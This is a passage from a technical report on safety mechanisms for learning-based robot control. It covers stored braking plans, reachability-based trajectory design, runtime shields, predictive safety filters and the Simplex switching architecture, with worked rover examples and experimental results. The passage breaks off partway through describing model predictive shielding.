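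The robot must also remain safe once it has stopped. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) calls a state that stays safe an invariably safe state, and gives a fully stopped robot as the usual example. However, stopping does not keep the robot safe in every task. Thumm and colleagues tested their method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. In one of them, the agent has to touch the correct button out of several. The button becomes invalid as soon as the agent touches it, so a robot standing on it breaks the rules without moving. Thumm and colleagues therefore had to leave the buttons out of their safety mechanism, and in training their protected agents touched wrong buttons but had no other collisions. In a more serious case described by Orzechowski and colleagues, a car that has stopped halfway across another lane is not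 safe, so a plan for merging or crossing needs a different ending, such as a gap in the traffic long enough to complete the manoeuvre.

The timer and the stored plan should run where the checking program cannot block them, because the plan is useless if that program freezes the computer that sends the braking commands.

Even when all the conditions hold, the scheme rejects some harmless actions. Suppose the rover could steer, and the agent meant to drive round the obstacle. At 0.6 m its plan would still fail the check, which tests whether the rover can stop in a straight line and ignores the turn the agent would have made next. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three related methods, describes this as a structural limitation. These methods often test whether a backup manoeuvre is possible rather than whether the agent's own behaviour would have remained safe.

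### Planning with a time limit

Reachability-based trajectory design (RTD), a method from the University of Michigan, does most of its computation before the robot sets off. In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2020) describe each manoeuvre of a wheeled robot by a parameter k, which consists of a speed and a turning rate. In advance, they compute every position that any part of the robot could reach while following each k. This reachable set allows for tracking error, the difference between the planned path and the path the robot drives. They store the set as a polynomial w(x, k) that is at least 1 wherever a robot following k could reach position x.

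During operation, the software places points around the outline of each obstacle. An optimiser then searches for the best k that keeps w(x, k) below 1 at every point. The points must be close enough together that the robot cannot reach the obstacle by pushing between them. In a test with a simulated passenger car, the researchers enlarged each obstacle by 5 cm and spaced the points 10 cm apart along its straight sides.

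Kousik and colleagues give the optimiser a fixed time limit, 0.5 s for a Segway and 0.375 s for a small car-like robot, rather than proving how long it takes. They terminate it when the time is up, and the robot then brakes within the reachable set of its previous plan. The time limit is safe because every plan includes room to stop.

This places two conditions on the design. A plan has to be long enough to contain the stop, and the sensors have to see far enough to check it. If τ is the planning time, D_stop the stopping distance and v_max the top speed, the duration T of a plan must satisfy

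T ≥ τ + D_stop / v_max,

and the sensors must detect every obstacle within a distance of

(T + τ) · v_max + 2ε,

where ε is the largest error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The second formula contains τ twice, once openly and once within T, because the robot keeps moving while it computes the plan. For the rover, T is at least 0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.35 s, and the sensors need a range of 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 m if position errors are negligible. Of this, the plan itself takes up 0.7 m, and the rover covers the remaining 0.2 m before the plan begins. The simulated passenger car, with a top speed of 15 m/s, needed a range of 42.4 m.

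Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model*, ran that test in a commercial simulator that models the engine, chassis and tyres. The car drove on ten versions of a two-lane track about 1 km long, each with 20 randomly placed stationary obstacles, and detected an obstacle only when it came within sensor range. The researchers compared RTD with a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which strings together random manoeuvres until it finds a good sequence, and with GPOPS-II, a commercial program that optimises the whole path. All three planners had 0.5 s for each plan in the first experiment, and RRT and GPOPS-II had more time in the second.

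| Planner | Time per plan | Average share of track completed | Crashes | Safe stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | limit 0.5 s | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| RRT | limit 0.5 s | 13% | 1 | 9 |
| GPOPS-II | limit 0.5 s | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| RRT | 5 s | 31% | 0 | 10 |
| GPOPS-II | 3.7 s on average, 73 s at most | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Without a time limit, GPOPS-II could plan a route around every track, but it never finished planning within 0.5 s. When that limit was enforced, the robot stayed safe but made no progress. A fallback can keep a robot safe when its planner is too slow, but the robot still needs a planner that meets the deadline to make progress. RTD took 0.09 s per plan on average, although its slowest search used the full 0.5 s.

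The RRT planner, which crashed once, also built a braking manoeuvre alongside each normal one, but it had to search for the braking manoeuvre randomly during the drive and could not always find one. RTD includes the room to brake in its reachable set from the beginning.

Ten tracks are too few to show that failures are rare, and all the obstacles stood still. The researchers also estimated the tracking error by fitting curves to simulation data, so the proof assumes the simulations included the worst case. The difference in planning time is still large enough to be convincing. The other two planners had to do most of their work during the drive.

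The Michigan group has also built versions of RTD for quadrotors, whose plans end in a hover, and for robot arms, whose plans end with every joint at rest. RTD does not involve learning, but a learning agent can choose k instead of the optimiser. The 2021 method of Shao and colleagues works this way and samples alternatives near a rejected action.

### A shield that checks more often than the agent acts

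An agent controlling a robot arm might choose the gripper's next position and leave the details to a path planner for several control periods. The designer must then decide whether to check each action once, before it starts, or repeatedly while the arm carries it out.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield that lets the agent pick any action, safe or not. While the arm moves, the shield repeatedly combines one short step of the intended movement with a full stop and checks the result against everywhere a nearby person could be by then. If the check passes, the arm takes the step; otherwise, it follows the last verified stop. Thumm and colleagues later extended the shield from arms to robots in general.

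Checking more often restricts the agent less. Suppose the rover's agent picks an action every 0.5 s, and a person may walk towards the rover at up to 1.6 m/s. A shield that checks each action once has to allow for 0.5 s of driving and 0.5 s of braking. In that second, the rover covers 1.5 m and the person up to 1.6 m, so the action is safe only if they start at least 3.1 m apart. A shield that checks every 0.1 s has to allow for only 0.1 s of driving before the 0.5 s of braking. The rover then covers 0.7 m and the person just under 1.0 m, so they need to start only about 1.7 m apart.

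At a distance of 2 m, the first shield therefore rejects the action. The second lets the rover begin and checks again 0.1 s later with a new measurement. The rover may be able to continue if the person has stood still or turned away, but it stops partway through the action if the person has come closer.

The drawback is a shorter deadline for each check, which Thumm and colleagues meet by keeping the geometry simple. For a wheeled robot, they treat the path between two checks as a straight line and add a margin around it to allow for the path's curve. The true path can deviate from the line by at most a(Δt)²/8, where a is the largest possible acceleration and Δt is the time between checks. For the rover, this is 4 × 0.1²/8 = 0.005 m, so an extra margin of 5 mm is enough. The robot's possible positions then form a rounded bar, and the computer can quickly test whether two such shapes overlap.

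Thumm and colleagues tested the general version in Safety Gym and on a six-joint robot arm working near a person. In the Safety Gym task of driving to a target between obstacles, the shielded agents had no violations during training. The arm's shield triggered a stop in 2.5% of the agent's steps over all of training and in up to 7.5% at the beginning. The researchers also developed ways to make these interventions less frequent by changing the action before it starts.

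In the Safety Gym experiment, the researchers gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, while the agent had to rely on the robot's laser scanner. They did this because one obstacle can hide another from the scanner, and a shield that allowed for everything that might be hidden would restrict the robot more. On a real robot, the shield would have to work from sensor data too.

### Falling back on the last solution of an optimiser

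A predictive safety filter also keeps an earlier plan in reserve, but the plan comes from an optimiser. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), a learning program proposes an action at each step. The optimiser then looks for a sequence of N control inputs that begins as close as possible to that action, keeps the system within its limits and ends in an invariant set, called the terminal safe set. The system applies the first input, and the optimiser solves the problem again at the next step.

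If the optimiser finds no solution, the system continues along the trajectory from the last successful optimisation. For example, if the rover is at 0.6 m and the agent proposes to hold its speed, the optimiser returns the same gentle braking as projection does, followed by full braking to a standstill. If the next optimisation fails, the rover applies the second input in this sequence. If the failures continue, it applies the remaining inputs in order and stops just short of the obstacle. The terminal set ensures that the sequence ends in a safe state.

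The filter can correct an action slightly, as projection does, while a shield of the simplest kind can only accept or reject it. However, the filter's computation is harder. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm uses the old trajectory when the problem is *infeasible*, meaning that no solution exists, but an optimiser may need a long time to establish that. A real-time version therefore also has to use the old trajectory when the optimiser hasn't finished by the deadline.

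The old trajectory remains exactly valid if the model is perfect, but in practice the system drifts further from it with every step at which the optimiser fails. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore surround the planned trajectory with a tube that widens over time. The optimiser has to keep the whole tube within the limits, which requires larger margins late in the plan than at the start. The tube contains the true state with a chosen probability, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

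A gust stronger than the model allows for can push the system to a state from which no safe sequence exists, and the stored one may no longer work either. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism. It lets the filter break its limits temporarily, but penalises violations to drive the system back towards states in which the original problem has a solution. The same mechanism helps a system that started in an unsafe state. It does not restore the original guarantee, since the system has already left its limits, but it gives the controller a sensible action when the induction proof no longer applies.

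### Moving and hidden obstacles

A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot avoid a driver who is determined to hit it. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019) therefore proves a form of passive safety, in which a robot is at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving. A stopped robot so defined is safe whatever other people do, which completes the induction proof.

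The definition is convenient but too lenient in some places, since a car that brakes to a stop in the fast lane is not at fault under it. Vaskov and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that would require the robot to leave others enough room to brake or swerve. Proving that the robot does this would depend on assumptions about how quickly and sensibly those people react.

The version of RTD for moving obstacles needs a longer sensor range, because an obstacle may be approaching the robot. The range becomes (T + τ) · (v_max + v_obs) + 2ε, where v_obs is the highest speed of any obstacle and T now lasts until the robot has stopped. For the rover, with people walking at up to 1.6 m/s, this gives (0.6 + 0.1) × 3.6, or about 2.5 m, compared with 0.9 m when nothing else moves. The formula somewhat overestimates the required range because it assumes the rover moves at full speed while braking.

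The software also has to check the plan at separate moments, and must not miss a collision between them. Vaskov and colleagues so add a margin b around each obstacle. If the robot is more than b from an obstacle at two successive checks, a collision between those checks would require the robot and obstacle to move more than 2b relative to each other, first closing the gap and then reopening it. Checks no more than 2b/(v_max + v_obs) apart are therefore enough to catch any collision. With a margin of 10 cm, the rover would have to check its plan about every 0.056 s, or 12 times for a plan of 0.6 s.

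In simulation, Vaskov and colleagues compared RTD with a planner that picks from a grid of ready-made paths. A Segway and a small electric vehicle each made 1,000 runs among moving boxes. With RTD, neither robot caused a collision. The Segway always reached its goal, and the vehicle did so in 90.7% of runs. The vehicle could not reverse, and obstacles sometimes trapped it. With the other planner, the Segway caused a collision in 7.6% of runs and the vehicle in 17.2%, although both drove faster on average.

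Every plan from the second planner also included a braking manoeuvre, so these collisions show that a stored stop is not enough. The robots did not follow their planned paths exactly, and the planner's only allowance for this was a margin that the researchers set by trial and error. They enlarged it until fewer than 10% of the Segway's runs and fewer than 20% of the vehicle's ended in a collision, which means the exact rates partly reflect their choice. The tests on real robots used virtual obstacles, so they do not show whether the sensors would have detected real ones in time.

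A robot also has to allow for obstacles it cannot see. In October 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco collided with a car that a bus had hidden from view, and in February 2024 another hit a cyclist who had been behind a lorry. The cautious solution is to assume that something is always there. Orzechowski and colleagues place an imaginary vehicle at every edge of the visible area from which traffic could cross the car's path. The computer works out every position this vehicle could reach at speeds from zero to 110% of the speed limit. A plan passes only if its stopping manoeuvre also avoids these positions. A hidden driver going faster than that would be considered at fault for the collision.

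In one simulation, a car joined a main road at a junction where a container blocked the view. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car kept its speed of 9 m/s until a real one appeared, then braked as hard as it could. This was too late to prevent a collision if the other driver was slightly over the speed limit and did not react. With the imaginary vehicle, the car slowed down as it approached and was able to give way. It was travelling at about 2.4 m/s when it reached the point where it could see far enough, and could have continued from that speed if the road had been clear.

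A check like this prevents the collision but can make the ride unpleasant, since the planner does not account for the hidden vehicle until the check fails. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) includes the fallback in the planning. Its planner builds a tree of possible manoeuvres several seconds ahead and keeps a branch only if it meets two conditions. The branch must avoid the visible vehicles if they behave as predicted, and the car must be able to stop safely from the end of the branch whatever the other vehicles do, including any that are still hidden. The planner then chooses the branch that gives the smoothest and quickest drive if no hidden vehicle appears. If no branch meets both conditions, the car carries out the stop that it verified in the previous cycle.

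Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car that approaches the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s. Near the top, its view ahead is only 15 m. It brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, so it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 11 m/s or less. They compared three versions of the planner, with and without a stationary vehicle behind the crest.

The version that ignored hidden vehicles kept driving at full speed and could not stop in time. The version with a separate safety check stopped just in time, but when the road was clear it also braked hard, then accelerated until it triggered the check again. The full planner slowed down early and gently in both cases and never triggered the check. All three versions followed a single lane in simulation and detected every visible vehicle perfectly. The paper reports no computation times. For real sensors, Nyberg and colleagues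 suggest treating a strip along the edge of the visible area as hidden too. The guarantee would then hold if the strip is wide enough to cover whatever the sensors miss.

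## Switching between the learned controller and a fallback

A stored stopping plan needs a new proof in every control period. Engineers can instead prove once, during design, that a simple controller keeps the machine safe whenever it starts in a certain region of states. During operation, a small program then only has to check that the machine is not about to leave that region. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture and goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha. His article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) is the usual reference, and a 1998 paper he co-wrote presents Simplex as a way to upgrade control software safely while the system is running.

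In a Simplex system for reinforcement learning, the agent's policy controls the machine in normal operation, and a simple controller takes over when the policy endangers the machine. A decision module chooses between them. Engineers must verify the simple controller and the decision module, but not the policy. This report calls the simple controller a failsafe controller; papers also call it a baseline, safe or high-assurance controller. Because the safety proof does not depend on the policy, developers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof.

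### The switching condition

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) bases the switching condition on the fallback's recoverable region, R. When the fallback is the rover's full braking, R is the set of states with v² ≤ 8d. The decision module must switch to the fallback whenever the policy's next action could take the rover out of R, because braking from outside R may be too late.

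If the policy's action stays fixed until the next check, the decision module can test that one action. However, many policies act more often than the module checks. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a code example in which a drone's unverified flight controller issues a command every 10 ms, while the decision module runs every 150 ms. Up to 15 commands can go to the motors between two checks. These commands can't be determined in advance, so the module's check has to cover the worst action the motors allow.

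Suppose the rover can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If it accelerates at a for a time T and then brakes at b, it needs a total distance of

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The module must switch when the obstacle is closer than this. At a speed of 2 m/s, the formula gives:

| Time to cover | Distance travelled | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Switch if closer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
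| 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 2.2 m/s | 0.605 m | 0.815 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.44 m | 2.4 m/s | 0.72 m | 1.16 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.25 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.125 m | 2.375 m |

Slower monitoring therefore makes the system more cautious. Lengthening the monitoring period from 0.1 s to 0.2 s moves the switching point back by 34.5 cm for the same rover and brakes. Not knowing the agent's action also makes the system more cautious. The worst-case rule makes the rover brake anywhere below 0.815 m, whereas a module that could test the proposed action would let it hold its speed for one more period from 0.7 m.

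Phan and colleagues describe three ways to implement the condition. The designer can shrink R in advance by the most the state can change in one step, and the module then switches as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region. This takes almost no computation during operation but is the most cautious of the three. If the model is deterministic, the module can simulate the proposed action for one step. Otherwise, it can compute the reachable set for one step and check whether any part of it lies outside R.

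### Why SOTER looks two periods ahead

SOTER, a programming framework for robots, generates the decision module automatically. The programmer supplies an unverified controller, a verified one, the decision module's period Δ and the switching conditions. The module switches to the verified controller if *any* sequence of actions could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. In SOTER, the verified controller must be able to keep the robot in the safe region indefinitely, so for the rover this region is R.

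The first Δ covers the time until the module's next check. The second covers the time the fallback may take to act, because the fallback is a separate program that runs on its own schedule, possibly only once per Δ. With Δ = 0.1 s, the module must allow for 0.2 s, so at 2 m/s the rover switches below 1.16 m rather than 0.815 m.

Suppose the rover is 1.2 m from the obstacle at a check, and the policy then accelerates as hard as it can. The module allows this, since 1.2 m is more than 1.16 m. By the next check, the rover is 0.99 m away and moving at 2.2 m/s, so the module switches. In the worst case, the fallback takes another 0.1 s to send its first command. By then the rover is 0.76 m away and moving at 2.4 m/s. It needs 0.72 m to stop, so it stops 4 cm from the obstacle.

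A module that checked only one period ahead would let the policy continue when the rover is 0.82 m from the obstacle. After one period of acceleration, the rover would be 0.61 m away and need 0.605 m to stop, so it would stop in time only if the brakes engaged immediately. With the fallback's 0.1 s delay, it would hit the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s.

Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe region by showing that each step of the switching logic preserves two conditions. Whenever the policy is in control, no action can take the robot out of the region before the next check. Whenever the fallback is in control, the robot is inside the region and the fallback keeps it there. The only assumption about the policy is that its commands belong to a known set, which for the rover means it cannot accelerate faster than 2 m/s².

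The same condition works for quantities other than distance. Desai and colleagues built a surveillance drone with a separate decision module for its battery. The module calculates the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ and switches to a landing program if the remaining charge might not be enough to land from its maximum height. Since a battery drains slowly, this module can use a longer Δ. A third module replaces faulty routes from the motion planner. Splitting the system this way keeps each proof small, but Desai and colleagues leave open what to do when a switch in one module requires a switch in another.

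In one experiment, a drone took 10 s to fly a short course with the unverified controller alone, but it sometimes collided. It took 24 s with the verified controller alone and 14 s when switching between the two.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the unverified controller stayed disabled after a switch until a person turned it back on. A learned policy makes frequent small mistakes, so under this rule the machine would soon run on its fallback permanently. Returning control to the policy as soon as the switching condition no longer holds avoids this, but it can make the system switch back and forth between the two controllers.

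The rover can chatter in this way under the two-period rule even if its brakes respond immediately. When it is 1.15 m away and moving at 2 m/s, the module switches to braking. After one period, the rover is 0.97 m away at 1.6 m/s, where the rule requires only 0.86 m, so the policy regains control. If the policy accelerates, the module has to switch again one period later, and the rover then brakes for two periods before the policy returns. Control has now switched four times in 0.4 s. The rover remains safe, but it lurches, which wears out the motors on a real machine.

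SOTER lets the programmer choose a smaller region in which the fallback returns control to the policy. The robot must remain safe for 2Δ from any state in this region, whatever the policy does, so the policy keeps control for at least one period. A smaller region lets the policy keep control for longer after each switch, but the fallback also stays in control for longer before returning it.

The fallback must also be able to bring the robot back into the smaller region where the policy may take over, and full braking may not do that. The rover that stopped 4 cm from the obstacle would have to be at least 6 cm away before the policy could take over, because even from rest it could accelerate for 0.2 s and then need room to stop. Since braking cannot move it farther away, it would stay there forever. SOTER therefore requires the fallback to return the robot to the smaller region in finite time.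 The safety proof does not need this condition, but the robot needs it to finish its task.

Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a fallback that meets this need. It brakes to a stop, picks a random safe direction, turns and drives that way until the policy can resume. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the module switches to the fallback if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. It returns control to the policy only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five control periods, so the policy keeps control for a while after each return. For other systems, Phan and colleagues simulate the policy for several steps and return control if it would not trigger another switch.

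Another remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, during which the fallback keeps control after each switch to it. Control theorists introduced dwell times because two controllers can each be stable on their own and still make a system unstable if they alternate too quickly. Each switch can disturb the system, and the disturbances build up if the next switch comes before the last disturbance has died away.

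Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used a dwell time on a parcel-delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The robot combines a reinforcement learning policy with a standard path-following controller as the fallback, which steers towards a point further along the path. They started from the fallback's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to bring the robot back to the path. They then removed states that break the 1 m limit, since the robot can swing too far out before it returns. The policy may act only if the predicted next state lies in the remaining region and the dwell time has passed since the last switch. In simulation, supported by preliminary field tests, the combined controller remained safe and performed about as well as established methods.

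A fixed dwell time has to suit the slowest recovery, so it is longer than most recoveries need. Some designers avoid switching and instead blend the two commands, with more weight on the fallback as danger increases. Blending makes the motion smoother but safety harder to prove. For example, if the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

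### Retraining the policy while the fallback drives

Neural Simplex keeps training the policy while the fallback has control, so that the policy is less likely to repeat its mistake after switching back. The policy proposes an action at every step, and a simulator computes the state it would lead to. Actions that would leave the recoverable region receive a large penalty (−20,000 for the rover), while reaching the target gives a reward of 10,000. The policy can therefore learn from dangerous actions without the real machine executing them.

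Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions among 12 fixed obstacles. The module switched to the fallback in 456 runs, and the fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which provided one update to the policy. They then tested the policy without its fallback on 1,000 new starting positions, ending a run as soon as the switching condition became true:

| Policy | Runs with a forward switch | Runs that reached the target |
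|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 |
| After 71,000 more updates of ordinary training | 108 | 668 |
| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training | 78 | 879 |

Ordinary training starts each run from a random position, whereas retraining takes place near the states in which the policy has just failed. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to retraining's concentration on the switching boundary. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may be specific to that layout.

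They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with diabetes. The controller cannot remove insulin after an overdose, so the fallback can only switch the pump off. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood sugar will not fall below the safe range once the pump is off. The policy left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The researchers had deliberately undertrained this policy, which makes the improvement look larger than it would for a policy ready for use.

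Even after retraining, the rover's policy triggered the switching condition in 8 of 1,000 runs. It still needs its fallback.

### Several fallbacks and regions built at run time

The policy has more freedom when the recoverable region is larger. If engineers can prove safety for only a small part of the true region, the module switches to the fallback too early. One reason the proven region may be small is that the proof must cover every situation the machine may encounter, such as the sharpest left and right bends, even if the path ahead is straight.

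In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing the proof into pieces. For a path-following robot, the state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. At design time, they first find an elliptical region around the path-following state in which the fallback provably steers the robot back to the path on any permitted bend. They then divide the remaining states into small cells and the possible bends into narrow ranges of curvature. For each range, they use reachability analysis to find the cells from which the fallback brings the robot into the ellipse without going more than 1 m off the path. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one fallback.

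During operation, the module estimates the range of curvature on the stretch ahead and accepts only cells that are safe for every curvature in that range. To do this, it only has to compare stored sets. The accepted region is always at least as large as the region that is safe for all bends, because the module leaves out curvatures outside the estimated range.

The method also allows several fallbacks. The researchers used two versions of the same path-following controller, a slower one with a larger safe region and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. The policy's action goes ahead if either fallback could recover from the predicted next state. If neither could, the robot uses the last fallback that passed this test. During a recovery, the module can switch to a quicker fallback but not back to a slower one, so it cannot alternate between them endlessly. The policy resumes once the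 robot is well inside the ellipse, and no fixed dwell time is needed.

In 1,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot always stayed within 1 m of the path. With both fallbacks available, the module switched at an average of 44 cm from the path, a small gain over the 41 cm with the slower fallback alone. With only the faster one, it switched at 39 cm. Recovery took an average of 2.5 s with both fallbacks, compared with 2.8 s for the slower one alone and 2.3 s for the faster one.

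On the real robot, predicting one 50 ms step ahead failed completely, because the equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. The researchers therefore predicted further ahead and measured the largest distance from the path on circles of three sizes, again with deliberate faults:

| Steps predicted | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
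| 5 | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The robot stayed within 1 m in every setup only when the module predicted 15 steps (0.75 s) ahead. With 10 steps, each fallback met the limit when used alone, but the robot exceeded it when the fallbacks were combined. The violations happened when the module switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Switching between proven fallbacks is safe in theory, but here each switch relied on a model that did not match the robot.

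Jäger and colleagues chose the number of prediction steps by experiment, so the proof does not cover the real robot. They recommend including wheel slip and motor delays in future design-stage analysis. They also let a neural network that imitates a human driver steer the robot around an urban test track, using a 12-step prediction. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one short intervention per run. These results are encouraging, but the circle tests provide stronger support for 15 steps than for 12.

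### Limiting how often the learned policy acts

A decision module can also limit the number of actions the learned policy may take. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) applies this approach to machines that must reach a goal and stay there. They assume that a fallback policy already does this reliably but inefficiently. Their program adds a learned base policy to improve performance and needs no model of the machine.

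The switching rule relies on the *critic*, a neural network that is trained along with the base policy and estimates the future return from each state. The program stores a previous critic value. If the current value exceeds the stored one by at least a fixed amount ν, the base policy may act, and the current value replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the base policy acts with a probability ρₜ, which decreases over time, and the fallback acts in the remaining cases. By default, the fallback also acts whenever the machine is at the goal.

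Suppose the critic's value starts at −10 and can never exceed 0, and ν is 0.5. The record can then rise at most 20 times. If ρₜ is 0.9ᵗ, the random rule adds at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 actions on average. The base policy therefore takes at most 30 actions on average, however long the machine runs. After the base policy's last action, the fallback stays in control and brings the machine to the goal. Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback alone eventually reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, so does the combination.

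This result sets no time limit. A second theorem does, under stronger assumptions. It gives the probability of coming within a distance d\* of the goal in the first (τ + t + 1)ℓ steps as at least

P(t) − C · β(δ, ℓ)/d\*.

τ is the largest number of times the record can rise, and P(t) is the probability that the random rule selects no base action from step t onwards. C is one more than the bound on the average number of base actions. β(δ, ℓ) is the expected distance from the goal after ℓ consecutive fallback actions from a start at most δ away.

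In the example, τ is 20 and C is 31. For t = 50, P(t) is about 0.95. If the random rule then never triggers, the base policy can act at most 70 times, so the first 71ℓ steps include at least one stretch of ℓ consecutive fallback actions. Suppose δ is 10 m and the fallback halves the expected distance every ten steps. With ℓ = 160, the theorem gives at least a 90% probability of coming within 10 cm of the goal in 11,360 steps, or 19 minutes at ten steps per second. The same kind of estimate for the fallback alone gives 100 steps, or ten seconds. The bound is valid but far too loose for mission planning.

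The theorem also requires the random rule to be inactive whenever the critic's value is below its starting value. The software's default settings omit this condition, so a user who wants the bound has to add it.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the program on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per setting. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, a well-trained base policy alone reached the goal in 77 trials with an average return of −341, and the fallback alone reached it in all 100 with −373. A cautious combination of the two also reached the goal in all 100 trials, and its average return of −203 was higher than either controller's alone.

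Results were worse when the base policy was poor. In a task with an underwater vehicle, the vehicle still reached the goal in every trial under the same cautious setting, but the average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. Under a setting that relied almost entirely on the poor policy, it reached the goal in only 10 trials. These results are consistent with the first theorem because it covers the long run, and each trial ended after 1,500 steps.

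Guaranteeing that the rover reaches the goal does not guarantee that it avoids accidents on the way. A single action from the base policy could drive it into an obstacle, and the rule does not prevent this. Malaniya and colleagues state this limit. A machine that can cause damage would also need a Simplex module to check the actions that the program lets through.

### When the switch or the fallback is late

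All the Simplex proofs assume that the decision module and the fallback run on time. In their longest test, Desai and colleagues flew the simulated drone for 104 hours and about 1,500 km. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The fallbacks took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time for the drone to recover.

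If the 109 successes exclude the crashes, as the description suggests, the protection failed in about a quarter of the dangerous situations. The framework's proof was correct, but its programs ran on ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee that a program starts on schedule. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, which is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with one.

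A decision module that is usually fast can still be late. Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions on the path-following robot. The average took 0.028 ms and the slowest 4.13 ms, well within the 50 ms period. But the slowest took nearly 150 times as long as the average, and decisions outside the sample could take even longer. The robot has a desktop-class Intel processor, so a smaller computer would need its own measurements. The researchers call for a formal timing analysis.

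The first protection against overload is to reserve processor time for the decision module and the fallback. A real-time operating system can give them the highest priority, so that they interrupt the policy whenever they are due. Engineers must then show that both finish within the period even in the slowest case, which is feasible for a short braking program but hard for a large neural network. Memory protection is also necessary, since a faulty policy program could otherwise overwrite the fallback's data.

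These measures do not help if the operating system crashes or the processor fails. The decision module and fallback can therefore run on a separate, simpler computer with its own power supply and connection to the motors. The main computer sends its commands through this second computer, which passes them on only if they are safe and arrive on time. The main computer also has to reset a hardware timer, called a watchdog, in every period. If the main computer stops responding, the timer runs out and the fallback takes over.

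The switching condition must account for the watchdog's delay. If the main computer crashes while the rover is accelerating, the motors may follow the last command until the timer runs out. With a 0.1 s timer and immediate braking afterwards, a rover moving at 2 m/s when the computer crashes needs 0.815 m to stop, as in the table above.

Restarting the main computer can clear a software fault and bring the policy back, but the machine needs a safe controller in the meantime. If the rover had only one computer and its motors kept accelerating during a 0.5 s restart, it would need 2.375 m to stop. If a second computer brakes the rover, the restart can take as long as necessary. A drone cannot cut its motors during a restart, so its second computer has to be able to make it hover or land.

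Separate computers still fail together if they depend on the same faulty sensor. SOTER's proof assumes that the software estimating the drone's position and speed is accurate within known bounds. If the rover's only distance sensor reports 2 m when the obstacle is 0.5 m away, the decision module will leave the policy in control, even if the module runs on time.

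## Checking safety by simulating the fallback

The designer of a Simplex system needs to know the fallback's recoverable region, and computing it in advance is often the hardest part of the design. A robot with a model of its own motion can instead simulate the fallback before accepting each action, starting from the state the action would lead to. If the simulated robot reaches a known invariant set without breaking a constraint, that state is recoverable and the robot can take the action.

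Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states the fallback passes through when it starts from x₀. The state x₀ is recoverable if one of the first N states lies in the invariant set and no state up to that point breaks a constraint. For the rover at 2 m/s, the simulation consists of five periods of full braking.

Those few model evaluations replace a grid of 10,000 points. The six-variable drone would need a grid of 10¹² points, but a 100-step simulation still takes only 100 evaluations. A new obstacle changes the constraints that the simulation tests, but it requires no new computation in advance. However, each result applies to only one state, so the computer has to repeat the simulation in every control period.

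The better the fallback, the more actions the agent can safely take. If the rover's fallback brakes at only 2 m/s², the rover needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the agent may hold that speed for another period only if the obstacle is at least 1.2 m away. With full braking, 0.7 m is enough.

### Model predictive shielding

Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania turned this idea into an algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. In each control period, model predictive shielding (MPS) works as follows:

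1. The computer predicts the state x′ that the agent's action leads to after one period.
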